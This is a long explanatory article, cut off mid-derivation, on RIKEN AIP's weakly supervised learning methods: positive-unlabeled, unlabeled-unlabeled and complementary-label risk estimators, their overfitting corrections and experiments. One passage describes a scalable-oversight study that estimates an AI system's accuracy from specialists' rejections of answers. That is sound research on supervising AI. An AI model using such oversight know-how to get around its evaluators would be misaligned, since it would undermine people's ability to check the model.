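# RIKEN AIP's research on weakly supervised learning: positive-unlabeled, unlabeled-unlabeled and complementary-label methods

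## What problem does RIKEN AIP's weakly supervised learning research address?

Weakly supervised learning means training a model from labels that are incomplete, indirect or inaccurate. Much of the research concerns classification, where a program (a classifier) assigns each example, such as a photograph or a patient record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary supervised learning needs the correct class of every training example. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) point out in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* that much of deep learning's success comes from large, accurately labeled training sets, but in many applications such sets are too expensive or impractical to collect.

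Masashi Sugiyama, Gang Niu and their collaborators have worked on this problem since 2013, for most of that time at the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), a Tokyo center of the Japanese research institute RIKEN. They work out how to estimate a classifier's error statistically from the available data, then train the classifier to minimize that estimate.

### Clicks without dislikes

*Recent Advances in Robust Machine Learning* (Sugiyama, 2022) introduces the subject with an example from online advertising. A system records which ads a user clicks. A click is good evidence that the user liked the ad, but the absence of a click is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the ad or may have liked it and had no time. The system therefore has some positive examples, many more unlabeled ones, and no confirmed negatives.

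Counting every unclicked ad as disliked can make a useless classifier appear more accurate than a perfect one. Suppose a user has seen 100 ads, likes 40 of them and has clicked 10 of those 40. The other 30 liked ads are then labeled as disliked, along with the 60 the user does dislike. A perfect classifier, which recognizes all 40 liked ads, disagrees with these labels on 30 ads, so its apparent error rate is 30%. A useless classifier that predicts "disliked" every time disagrees on only 10, so its apparent error rate is 10%, although its true error rate is 40%. More data would not help, because the percentages would be the same for 10,000 ads in the same proportions.

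Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, sort the approaches to this problem that predate the RIKEN group's methods into two families. Some guess which unlabeled examples are negative and then train as usual, so their results depend heavily on the guessing rule. Others treat unlabeled examples as negative but give them less weight, and finding good weights takes a lot of computation.

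### Loss, risk and estimates of risk

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the true class. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss on new data, which for the zero-one loss is its error rate. Practitioners can't compute the risk exactly because it depends on unseen examples, so they estimate it by averaging the loss over a sample. Empirical risk minimization trains a classifier by searching a set of models for the one with the smallest estimated risk.

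The zero-one loss is hard to minimize because it jumps from 0 to 1. Sugiyama (2024) notes in *Machine Learning from Weak Supervision* that minimizing it directly is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general), so training uses a smoother substitute. Kiryo and colleagues use the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(ty)), where t is the classifier's numerical output and y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. An output of 2 gives a loss of about 0.12 if the user liked the ad and about 0.88 if not.

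The share of positives in the population is the class prior, written π. It allows the risk to be split by class:

risk = π × (average loss on positives) + (1 − π) × (average loss on negatives)

Suppose the user who likes 40% of ads (π = 0.4) has labeled 5 liked ads and 10 disliked ones, and a classifier gets one ad in each group wrong. Its estimated risk is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. Dividing the two mistakes by fifteen ads would give 0.13, which is slightly off because liked ads make up only a third of this sample. Click data has no ads labeled as disliked, so the second term of the sum can't be estimated this way.

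An estimate from fifteen ads is unreliable, and another fifteen might give 0.06 or 0.22. A risk estimator is unbiased if its average over many such samples equals the true risk, for a classifier fixed before sampling. Consistency means that as the data grow, the estimate converges to the true risk, or the trained classifier converges to the best one in its model class. An estimator can be slightly biased at every sample size and still be consistent. The shortcut with the clicks is neither unbiased nor consistent, because its estimate for the perfect classifier converges to 30% when the true risk is zero.

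An unbiased risk estimate does not prevent overfitting. Training compares many candidate classifiers on one sample and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk, which may be low partly by chance. A flexible model such as a deep neural network can fit random variation in its training sample so closely that the estimated risk keeps falling while the error on new data rises.

### What the annotator supplies

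The group has studied many kinds of weak label. Three of them carry most of the theory.

In positive-unlabeled (PU) data, some examples are confirmed positives, and the rest are an unlabeled mixture of positives and negatives. Clicks are one source of such data. Sugiyama mentions another, the friend lists of a social network, which record friends but not non-friends. PU methods also need the class prior. Researchers usually treat it as known in the theory, but in practice analysts can estimate it from the same data under further assumptions.

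Unlabeled-unlabeled (UU) data consist of two sets of unlabeled examples, and the annotator supplies only the share of positives in each set. For example, one set could be records from a specialist clinic where 60% of patients have some disease, and the other could be records from a general practice where 10% do, with every diagnosis removed. The sets must differ in these shares and in nothing else, so sick patients at the clinic must resemble sick patients at the practice, and likewise for the healthy. PU data are the extreme case in which one set is entirely positive.

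In problems with more than two classes, an annotator can give a complementary label, which names a class to which the example does *not* belong. In *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019) describe collecting these labels by picking a class at random and asking a worker whether the example belongs to it. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary one. With ten classes, each equally likely to be picked, an accurate worker will answer no nine times out of ten on average. Each no carries much less information than a true label, but the worker never has to search a long list of classes for the right one, which Sugiyama calls "extremely painful".

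People may hesitate to answer a direct question about money or religion but be willing to say that their answer matches somebody else's. The group has therefore also built classifiers from pairs of people who gave matching or differing answers.

These methods differ from clustering, which uses no labels and groups examples by resemblance. Clustering yields a classifier only if the clusters happen to match the classes. Ads might cluster into cars, holidays and insurance, for example, while a user likes some ads in each group. Semi-supervised learning, in its standard form, starts with a few labels of every class and a large unlabeled set, and often spreads the labels along the clusters. In the 2022 talk, Sugiyama marked both approaches as giving no guarantee for prediction, but in the 2024 lecture he called semi-supervised learning sometimes very useful, though not that different from clustering.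 Ishida and colleagues, however, count semi-supervised learning as a kind of weak supervision, and the group has its own version, which combines PU estimates with ordinary ones and needs no assumption about clusters.

### Rewriting the risk, then correcting the estimate

The group's methods share a two-step plan. The first step, risk rewriting, expresses the risk through distributions from which data are available. In the click example, all the ads together are a mixture of liked and disliked ads in known proportions. The calculation starts with a classifier's average loss on all ads, computed as though the user disliked every one. It then subtracts the liked ads' contribution to that loss, which can be estimated from the clicked ads. This leaves the disliked ads' contribution, without anyone having to identify a disliked ad. The calculation requires the clicked ads to be a fair sample of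 the liked ads, which is not obvious, since users may click mainly on what they like most.

The correction is needed because the estimate subtracts one sample average from another, so it can be negative even though an average loss cannot. Training a flexible model will lead to classifiers for which it is negative. The group therefore modifies the estimate so that negative values cannot lower the training objective. The modified estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but the group proves that it is still consistent.

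Sugiyama presents the plan as a general framework that works with any loss, classifier and optimizer and can combine different kinds of weak information. This generality is a large part of its appeal, because a new form of weak label requires a new rewriting, but much of the rest can be reused.

### The people and the center

The earliest of these estimators are older than AIP. Marthinus du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama published a method for two unlabeled sets in 2013 and unbiased PU estimators in 2014 and 2015. RIKEN founded AIP in 2016 under Japan's education and science ministry. Complementary labels and the non-negative correction followed in 2017. In August 2022, MIT Press published the group's textbook, *Machine Learning from Weak Supervision*, by Sugiyama, Han Bao, Takashi Ishida, Nan Lu, Tomoya Sakai and Niu.

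Sugiyama has directed AIP since 2016 and has been a professor at the University of Tokyo since 2014, according to RIKEN AIP's profile *Masashi Sugiyama*. He also leads the group's team within AIP, which develops algorithms for accurate learning from limited information, according to RIKEN's page *Imperfect Information Learning Team*. AIP began as a ten-year ministry project and announced in 2025 that it would continue after the project ended. In 2026 it reorganized into three groups and placed the team in the Mathematical Intelligence Group, which Sugiyama directs.

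Niu completed a doctorate under Sugiyama at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2013. In *Gang Niu (Senior Research Scientist at RIKEN)*, Niu lists a period at the Chinese technology company Baidu, an assistant professorship at the University of Tokyo from 2015, a move to RIKEN in 2018 and promotion to senior research scientist in 2023. Ishida, another former doctoral student of Sugiyama's, is an associate professor at the University of Tokyo. In 2026, Ishida also reported being a research scientist at AIP and working part-time at the company Sakana AI. Whether Niu and Ishida are still in the team is a little unclear. RIKEN's team listing included both in August 2026, and Wang and colleagues gave Niu's affiliation as RIKEN that month, but RIKEN AIP's own member list had neither name in September 2026.

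### Reliability, and what it has to do with AI safety

In the 2022 talk, Sugiyama describes the goal as "reliable learning from limited information". Scarce supervision is one of four threats to that goal, alongside biased data, wrong labels and deliberate attacks. "Reliable" here means that, if certain assumptions about the data hold, the error estimate and the trained classifier provably approach the right values as the sample grows.

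Labels can be missing for several reasons, and more money would fix only some of them. Sugiyama names medicine, disaster response, robotics and brain research as fields where large labeled datasets are unavailable. *Weakly Supervised Machine Learning*, Sugiyama's University of Tokyo project summary, cites privacy as well as cost. Ishida and colleagues imagine a survey with very private questions, where the software converts each respondent's true answer into a complementary label before storing it, so the database never contains the true answer. In other cases, labels are missing because of how the data was collected. For example, click logs don't record what users dislike, and a company cannot access its rivals' customer records.

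A risk estimate is more useful than a training method alone because developers can also use it for validation. They normally choose settings and decide when to stop training by checking the error on a labeled validation set. An earlier complementary-label method by Yu and colleagues (2018) could train without true labels but supplied no risk estimate, so its users still needed true labels for this check. In the private survey, true labels may not be available. The estimator of Ishida and colleagues works on complementary validation data, so developers can use it to tune either method. Kiryo and colleagues also use their PU estimator for both training and validation.

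This is a real advantage, but its weakness is that training and validation rely on the same assumptions. An analyst who believes that users like 40% of ads when the true figure is 20% will train on a distorted objective and then validate with a distorted score. The procedure may not reveal the mistake, though a modest set of true labels would. In talks in 2022 and 2024, Sugiyama listed handling modeling error as an open problem for methods that model how the data became corrupted, and suggested working with partial knowledge of that process. Wang and colleagues concede that the conditions behind earlier complementary-label methods often don't hold in practice.

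This research was not originally about AI safety in the sense of keeping powerful AI systems under human control. AIP now uses the word "safety" for the aims of the whole Mathematical Intelligence Group, and it has a separate AI Safety and Reliability Unit under Hiromi Arai, whose topics include privacy and fairness. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), which ML Anthology's *Ishida, Takashi* lists as an ICLR 2026 paper, links the research to AI safety more specifically. Scalable oversight means finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check in full. Yin and colleagues observe that a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease, and this judgment is a complementary label. They send each multiple-choice question to a randomly chosen specialist, who is responsible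 for one of the options and accepts or rejects it. They then use the rejections to estimate an AI system's accuracy without an answer key.

They tested this on language-model benchmarks, including medical and financial ones. They also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance. The method needs more judgments than ordinary labeling does. By their formula, when questions have four options and the system is right half the time, it takes five complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. The guarantee covers accuracy on questions with a fixed list of options, one of them correct, and it holds only if specialists are right when they rule out an answer. If a cardiologist wrongly rules out heart disease, a correct answer counts as a mistake, and collecting more labels from the same cardiologist will not fix that.

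## How can a classifier learn from positive and unlabeled data, or from unlabeled data alone?

### Deriving the PU risk

Confirmed positives are enough to estimate the positive part of the risk, so only the negative part needs rewriting. Because a share π of the unlabeled examples are positive, treating them all as negative gives an average loss with two components:

average loss on unlabeled data treated as negative = π × (average loss on positives treated as negative) + (1 − π) × (average loss on negatives)

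The last term is the missing negative part of the risk. Rearranging isolates it:

(1 − π) × (average loss on negatives) = (average loss on unlabeled data treated as negative) − π × (average loss on positives treated as negative)

Both quantities on the right need only positive and unlabeled samples. Adding the positive part gives the full formula:

PU risk = π × (average loss on positives) − π × (average loss on positives treated as negative) + (average loss on unlabeled data treated as negative)

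The user who likes 40 of 100 ads has clicked 10 of them. If a classifier recognizes 8 of the 10 clicked ads and predicts "liked" for 38 of the 100, the positive part of the risk under the zero-one loss is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. If every ad counted as disliked, those 38 predictions would be wrong, a loss of 0.38. Liked ads account for 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of that loss, which leaves 0.06 for the disliked ads and a total risk of 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. The formula also ranks the two classifiers from the earlier click example correctly, giving their true error rates of 0 for the perfect one and 0.4 for the one that always predicts "disliked".

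The mixture here is all 100 ads, including the clicked ones. Removing the clicked ads would leave 90, of which 30 are liked, so π would be 1/3 instead of 0.4. Kiryo and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming two independent samples, one from the positives and one from the whole population.

### The 2014 and 2015 estimators

The first version of the estimator worked only with certain losses. In *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama required a symmetric loss, meaning that an example's loss as a positive and its loss as a negative add up to 1. The two terms for positives then merge:

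PU risk = 2π × (average loss on positives) + (average loss on unlabeled data treated as negative) − π

For the classifier above, this is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.38 − 0.4, or 0.14 again. Standard software can minimize it by separating positives from unlabeled examples, with different weights on the two groups. Earlier methods had to search for good weights, but here π determines them.

The commonly used hinge loss is not symmetric. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that using it in this formula adds an unwanted penalty, proportional to π, on positives with large outputs, so a classifier that separates the classes perfectly may not have the lowest score. They compared the hinge loss with the symmetric ramp loss on handwritten digits, separating 0 from each of the other nine digits. With 90% positives, the hinge loss gave an error of about 9.9% in all nine tasks, roughly what a classifier would get by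 calling everything positive. The ramp loss gave errors between 1.4% and 8.9%. Across the nine tasks and six class priors, the ramp loss had the lower error in 49 of 54 comparisons.

Symmetric losses have a drawback: they are not convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so if an optimizer reaches a low point, no other point is lower. A symmetric loss and its mirror image must add up to a constant. Two bowl-shaped curves can do that only if both are straight lines, and a sloping line eventually goes below zero, which a loss cannot do. Training with a symmetric loss may therefore stop at a solution that is not the best one.

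The same three researchers addressed this in *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015). Their estimator is the full PU formula, with the two terms for positives kept separate, and it is unbiased for any loss. For some convex losses, the loss when an example is treated as positive minus the loss when it is treated as negative equals −t, where t is the classifier's output. The two terms then reduce to −π times the average output on positives. This is linear in t, so adding it to the remaining convex term keeps the sum convex. The table shows which losses meet this condition, according to Kiryo and colleagues.

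| Loss | Formula (z = output × true class) | Symmetric, as in 2014 | Convex PU risk, as in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | yes | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(z)) | yes | no |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | no | no |
| Squared (scaled) | (z − 1)²/4 | no | yes |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−z)) | no | yes |
| Double hinge | max(0, (1 − z)/2, −z) | no | yes |

Convexity helps only if the classifier's output is a linear function of its parameters. Training a deep network is a non-convex problem whatever the loss. In the talk *Recent Advances on Positive-Unlabeled (PU) Learning* (2017), Niu therefore recommended the logistic or double hinge loss for simple models on small datasets, and the sigmoid loss for deep networks.

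### When PU learning can beat ordinary supervised learning

PU learning sometimes gives better classifiers than PN learning, although it uses no labeled negatives. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, set out to explain why. They studied the estimation error, which is the gap in risk between the trained classifier and the best one in its model class. With n_P positives, n_N negatives and n_U unlabeled examples, they proved these upper bounds, each of which holds with high probability:

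PN error ≤ C × (π/√n_P + (1 − π)/√n_N)

PU error ≤ C × (2π/√n_P + 1/√n_U)

The factor C is the same in both. The positives count double in the PU bound because they also help to estimate the negative part of the risk. Subtracting π/√n_P from both sides shows that the PU bound is tighter exactly when

π/√n_P + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

Suppose that π = 0.5 and an analyst has 100 positive and 10,000 unlabeled examples. The left side is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. With 50 labeled negatives, the right side is about 0.071, so PU learning has the tighter bound. With 100 negatives, the right side is 0.05, so PN learning has the tighter bound. The two sides are equal at about 69 negatives. In effect, a large unlabeled sample can give a more precise estimate of the negative part than a small sample of true negatives.

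More unlabeled data would not change the result for 100 negatives, because the left side can never fall below 0.05. Such ties are rare, however. Niu and colleagues also considered NU learning, which uses labeled negatives and unlabeled data. They proved that with unlimited unlabeled data, exactly one of PU and NU learning has a tighter bound than PN learning, unless n_P/n_N equals π²/(1 − π)². PN learning therefore comes second of the three. Niu cited this as a reason to combine PN learning with either PU or NU learning, but not PU with NU.

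A method with a tighter upper bound on its error can still produce a less accurate classifier, because the actual error may be far below the bound. For example, PU learning could have a bound of 0.20 and an error of 0.15 while PN learning has a bound of 0.25 and an error of 0.05. The condition uses only π and the sample sizes, and ignores how much the classes overlap. Niu and colleagues argue that the comparison is still informative because they derived both bounds with the same proof technique. That is reasonable, but it does not show that both bounds are equally loose.

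The proof also assumes that π is known, that the loss is symmetric and doesn't change too abruptly, and that training finds the true minimum. The model class must also be limited enough that its capacity to fit random noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Kiryo and colleagues point out that the bounds become trivial for extremely flexible models.

Experiments with simple models supported the condition. Niu and colleagues generated points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, with 45 positives, 5 negatives and π = 0.5. For these numbers, PU learning has the tighter bound once there are more than 45 unlabeled points. The measured error curves crossed at nearly the same places as the theoretical ones. Results on nine benchmark datasets mostly agreed with the theory, although NU learning's errors did not fall as the amount of unlabeled data grew, perhaps because five negatives were too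 few to learn from. All these tests used at most a few hundred training examples.

Niu used the theory to advise analysts whose PU classifier performs badly. They should first label some negatives and try PN learning. If that fails too, the model is probably unsuitable. If it works, they should compare π/√n_P with (1 − π)/√n_N. More unlabeled data may be enough if the first is smaller, but PU learning needs more labeled positives if it is larger.

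### Why one unlabeled set is not enough

PU learning still needs some confirmed positives. In *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved that risk rewriting can work without labeled examples if there are two unlabeled sets, but not if there is only one, even if the analyst knows the share of positives in it.

With one set, a rewriting would have to take the loss on each unlabeled example as a positive, multiply it by a constant a, add b times its loss as a negative, and average the results. The same a and b would have to give the true risk for every possible classifier. Three classifiers are enough to show that no such constants exist. With the zero-one loss, the argument runs as follows:

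1. A classifier that calls everything positive has a true risk of 1 − π. The formula gives b, so b must be 1 − π.
2. A classifier that calls everything negative has a true risk of π. The formula gives a, so a must be π.
3. A perfect classifier has a true risk of 0. If the unlabeled set has a share θ of positives, the formula gives θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π, which is above zero whenever both classes exist.

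For example, if π and θ are both 0.3, the formula gives the perfect classifier a risk of 0.42. The third step assumes that the classes do not overlap, since otherwise no classifier would be perfect. Lu and colleagues extend the proof to bounded losses such as the sigmoid loss.

The theorem still allows clustering, but the analyst would have no risk estimate of this kind to minimize or to check the clusters with.

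### Why two sets are enough

A second set with a different share of positives provides the missing information. Suppose positives make up 90% of the first set and 40% of the second. A good classifier predicts "positive" for about 90% of the first and 40% of the second, but a classifier that ignores the true classes generally doesn't reproduce that difference.

Let θ and θ′ be the two shares, with θ the larger, and let π be the share in the population where the classifier will be used. Each set is a known mixture of the same two unknown distributions, one of positives and one of negatives. That gives two equations with two unknowns, and solving them leads to the following formula:

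UU risk = a × (average loss on the first set treated as positive) + b × (average loss on the first set treated as negative) + c × (average loss on the second set treated as negative) + d × (average loss on the second set treated as positive)

The table gives the four coefficients. The two numerical columns use π = 0.3.

| Coefficient | Formula | θ = 0.9, θ′ = 0.4 | θ = 0.9, θ′ = 0.8 | θ = 1, θ′ = π |
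|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1 − θ′)π/(θ − θ′) | 0.36 | 0.60 | π |
| b | −θ′(1 − π)/(θ − θ′) | −0.56 | −5.60 | −π |
| c | θ(1 − π)/(θ − θ′) | 1.26 | 6.30 | 1 |
| d | −(1 − θ)π/(θ − θ′) | −0.06 | −0.30 | 0 |

When positives make up 0.9 of the first set and 0.4 of the second, a perfect classifier's estimated error is 0.36 × 0.1 − 0.56 × 0.9 + 1.26 × 0.4 − 0.06 × 0.6 = 0, the correct value. The last column gives the PU formula, where the first set is confirmed positives and the second is ordinary unlabeled data. Shares of 1 and 0 give PN learning, which uses labeled positives and negatives.

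The coefficients grow as the shares approach each other, because all four have θ − θ′ in the denominator. With shares of 0.9 and 0.8, the estimate subtracts 5.6 times one average from 6.3 times another, which magnifies the random error in both. Since c is five times as large as before, its term needs 25 times as many examples for the same precision. Lu and colleagues' error bound worsens in the same way, but they prove the method is consistent as long as the shares differ.

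The guarantee has two main assumptions. The two unlabeled sets and the population the classifier is later used on must differ only in their shares of positives. The analyst must also know all three class priors, which Lu and colleagues say cannot be determined from unlabeled data alone.

Wu, Xia and colleagues, including Niu and Sugiyama, relax the second assumption in *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023). Their method uses two or more unlabeled sets, and the user only has to know, for one pair of sets, which has more positives. It provisionally labels one set in the pair positive and the other negative, then selects the examples whose labels are most likely to be right. It uses these examples to estimate the class priors of all the sets, then trains a classifier with an existing method for unlabeled sets. The method also assumes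 that neither class's distribution contains the other as a component.

### UU learning in experiments

Lu and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, turning each into a two-class problem, such as even versus odd digits or animals versus vehicles. They compared UU learning with supervised training on 10% and on 100% of the labels. The table shows average test errors over ten runs.

| Dataset | 10% of labels | UU, shares 0.9 and 0.1 | UU, shares 0.8 and 0.2 | All labels |
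|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.56% | 2.37% | 2.55% | 1.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4.76% | 2.94% | 3.35% | 2.90% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.28% | 2.69% | 3.99% | 2.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 12.53% | 10.97% | 11.64% | 9.26% |

UU learning had a lower error than training on a tenth of the labels in every case, although the difference on SVHN with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 was not statistically significant. These conditions are favorable because, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, labeling everything in one set positive and everything in the other negative would be right 90% of the time. In a separate experiment on MNIST, the error rose from 2.31% with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 to 4.24% with shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

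They also compared UU learning with earlier methods for two unlabeled sets on smaller datasets. UU learning was best or tied for best in all ten cases by their statistical test. Its advantage was largest when one class was rare. On a digit dataset with 90% positives, its error was 6.2%, against 9.8% for the best earlier method. Some of the earlier methods minimize the balanced error, which gives both classes equal weight however common they are. This made little difference when the classes were equally common, and the best earlier method came within 0.2 percentage points of UU learning on both datasets.

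### Two recent uses

*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, February 2025) uses UU learning to improve the labels that a large language model gives to text and other data. Asano is at the University of Tokyo and AIP, Kozuno at the company OMRON SINIC X, and Baba at the University of Tokyo. The language model first sorts a collection into apparent positives and apparent negatives. Because it makes mistakes, both groups are mixtures, but the first usually has a higher share of positives. A second model learns from the two groups, using a UU risk modified to limit the damage from negative risk estimates, and then relabels the whole collection. The procedure repeats this for five rounds. One version uses 50 human-labeled examples to estimate the share of positives in each group.

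The researchers tested this on six tasks, including Romanian satire, patents on green plastics and the binding of molecules to a coronavirus protein. Accuracy generally rose over the rounds. On the three harder tasks, the method outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, leading language models at the time, when those models revised their own answers. Revision made GPT-4o's labels worse on the patent and protein tasks. The new method improved accuracy only slightly in one fake-news test where the initial labels were about 60% accurate, though it did improve accuracy on the protein task, where the initial labels were about 55% accurate.

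The theory of Lu and colleagues does not cover this use, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. The theory requires the positives in the two groups to be alike, but here they differ because a language model tends to recognize the obvious positives and miss the subtle ones. The mismatch is worse in later rounds, when the previous classifier has separated the groups.

Positives and negatives can also change between training and use. For instance, malicious software looks different once attackers invent new techniques. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, published by Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues in September 2026, adapted UU learning to this problem. They work at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, not at RIKEN. Their method starts with two large unlabeled sets from the old conditions and two small ones from the new. It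 estimates how much more common each kind of example is under the new conditions and weights the old examples accordingly. With the UU rewriting, both the weights and the weighted risk can be estimated without labels. The method does not require knowledge of what kind of change occurred, but it does require the class priors of all four sets and of the population where the classifier will be used.

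Kumagai and colleagues tested it in seven settings, six with artificial changes to image data and one with diabetes records from different racial groups. It was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, in six of the seven, but it had the highest average accuracy outright in only three. It was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the same method without the weights in one digit task, and less than one point more accurate in the other five image settings. On the diabetes records, it was 0.3 points less accurate than the unweighted version.

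## Why do these methods overfit, and how well do the corrections work?

The PU and UU formulas subtract one sample average from another, so a flexible model can lower its estimated risk by increasing the subtracted average, without classifying any better.

### How the estimated risk falls below zero

Suppose that π = 0.4 and a network has an average loss of 0.10 on the labeled positives, 0.90 on the same examples treated as negative, and 0.30 on the unlabeled data treated as negative. PU learning with the unbiased estimator (uPU) then gives a risk of

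0.4 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.30 = −0.02

No classifier has a risk below zero. The error comes from the last two terms, which estimate the part of the risk due to negative examples and add up to −0.06. If the labeled positives were typical, the positives hidden in the unlabeled data would alone contribute 0.36 to the unlabeled loss, but the whole unlabeled loss is only 0.30. The network must therefore be giving the labeled positives higher outputs than the hidden ones. A small gap could be due to chance, but a flexible network widens it by memorizing which positives have labels.

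In the click example, the user likes 40 of 100 ads and has clicked 10. A classifier that has memorized the 10 clicked ads and predicts "disliked" for everything else makes no mistakes on the labeled positives. Its estimated error is 0 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 = −0.3, while a perfect classifier's is 0. Minimizing the estimate therefore favors the memorizing classifier, which will miss every liked ad it has not seen before. The estimate can't fall below −π with the sigmoid loss, but it has no lower limit with an unbounded loss such as the logistic loss.

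Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training classifiers to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. With a linear model, the correction described below made no difference. With a small neural network, uPU's training risk fell below zero. Its test risk was at first lower than that of a network trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but ended higher.

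### The non-negative correction

Their remedy, nnPU, replaces the estimated negative part with zero whenever it falls below zero:

nnPU risk = π × (average loss on positives) + max(0, (average loss on unlabeled data treated as negative) − π × (average loss on positives treated as negative))

For the network above, this is 0.04 + max(0, −0.06) = 0.04.

The formula removes the reward for going below zero, but it can't identify a classifier that has memorized its data. The one that memorized the 10 clicked ads now scores 0, the same as a perfect classifier. How training proceeds therefore matters as much as the formula. The algorithm works on mini-batches, small random portions of the data that each contain positive and unlabeled examples:

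1. Compute the estimated negative part on the mini-batch.
2. If it is at least −β, take an ordinary training step, which lowers the full PU risk on that mini-batch.
3. If it is below −β, take a step in the direction that *raises* the negative part, with the step size multiplied by γ.
4. Move on to the next mini-batch, and reshuffle the data after each full pass.

The tolerance β is there because a small batch's risk estimate can fall below zero by chance. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales the reversed step. Kiryo and colleagues used β = 0 and γ = 1 throughout, so any estimate below zero triggered a full reversed step.

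With the losses above, the mini-batch's negative part would be −0.06, so the algorithm would reverse the step. The reversed step lowers the network's outputs on the labeled positives and raises them on the unlabeled examples, which narrows the gap that memorization created. If the algorithm instead minimized the nnPU formula directly, the maximum would be zero on that batch, so the network would learn only from the positive term and its outputs on the labeled positives would rise further.

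### Why the estimator is biased but consistent

The nnPU estimate is never lower than the uPU estimate and is sometimes higher. Since uPU is right on average, nnPU is too high on average, unless the part of the estimate for the negative class can never fall below zero.

This bias disappears quickly as the data grow. If a fixed classifier's true negative part is at least α, and its losses lie between 0 and 1, then

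probability of a negative part below zero ≤ exp(−2α² / (π²/n_P + 1/n_U))

With α = 0.05, π = 0.4 and 50,000 unlabeled examples, the bound is about 4.6% for 100 positive examples and less than one in a trillion for 1,000. The nnPU estimate converges to the true risk at the same rate as the uPU estimate, with its error shrinking in proportion to π/√n_P + 1/√n_U. Kiryo and colleagues also proved that nnPU can have a smaller mean squared error than uPU despite its bias, under conditions that include a symmetric loss and far more unlabeled than positive examples.

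These results apply to a single classifier chosen before sampling. A second theorem shows that the trained classifier's risk converges to the lowest in the model class. It assumes bounded outputs and most of the conditions behind the group's earlier PU error bound, but the loss need not be symmetric. It also requires the negative part to be above some fixed α for every classifier in the class.

That last condition is easy to meet, but it makes the guarantee weak at realistic sample sizes. A classifier that calls everything negative has almost no loss on negatives. With the sigmoid loss, outputs limited to between −5 and 5, and π = 0.4, its negative part is about 0.004. For 1,000 positives and 50,000 unlabeled examples, the bound then gives a probability above 80%. The theorem shows that the correction does no harm with enough data, but experiments are needed to show whether it helps a deep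 network trained on 1,000 positives.

### The 2017 experiments

Kiryo and colleagues trained deep networks on four datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, newsgroup posts (20News) and a large numerical dataset called epsilon. Each PU method had 1,000 labeled positives and used the whole training set as unlabeled data. They repeated the experiments on ten random samples. uPU overfitted on all four datasets, but nnPU did not.

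Kiryo and colleagues also compared nnPU with ordinary PN learning. nnPU had lower test risk on MNIST, epsilon and CIFAR-10, and about the same on 20News. The PN networks had the same 1,000 positives but only about 250 to 560 negatives, depending on the dataset. They chose those numbers using the group's earlier theory, so that PU learning could have the tighter error bound given enough unlabeled data. The experiments therefore show that nnPU can beat PN learning with a few hundred negatives, which is much easier than beating full supervision.

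A further test gave nnPU a wrong class prior, between 0.8 and 1.2 times the true value. On MNIST, larger errors in the prior gave worse results, and underestimates hurt more than overestimates. On the other three datasets, nnPU did best with a prior that was too high, at 1.1 times the true value on epsilon and 20News and 1.2 times on CIFAR-10.

Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a higher prior moves nnPU further from uPU and so protects it better against overfitting. Arithmetic supports this. If the true prior is 0.40 and the analyst enters 0.48, the estimated negative part for a perfect classifier is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08, so the correction starts before any overfitting has occurred. If the analyst enters 0.32, the estimate is +0.08, and a network can memorize a good deal before the correction starts. The result is reassuring for small errors in the prior, but it also suggests that nnPU still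 overfits somewhat with the correct prior. The test did not cover large errors, such as believing that users like 40% of ads when they like 20%.

### Correcting the UU risk

UU learning has the same weakness in both halves of the risk, because neither class has labeled examples. In *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained several networks with different losses and optimizers. Test error tended to start rising at about the time the estimated risk went below zero, which they treat as evidence, though not proof, of a causal link. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, did not solve the problem.

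Their correction regroups the four terms of the UU formula by class. With the coefficients a, b, c and d from the previous section, of which b and d are negative or zero, the two groups are:

positive part = a × (average loss on the first set treated as positive) + d × (average loss on the second set treated as positive)

negative part = c × (average loss on the second set treated as negative) + b × (average loss on the first set treated as negative)

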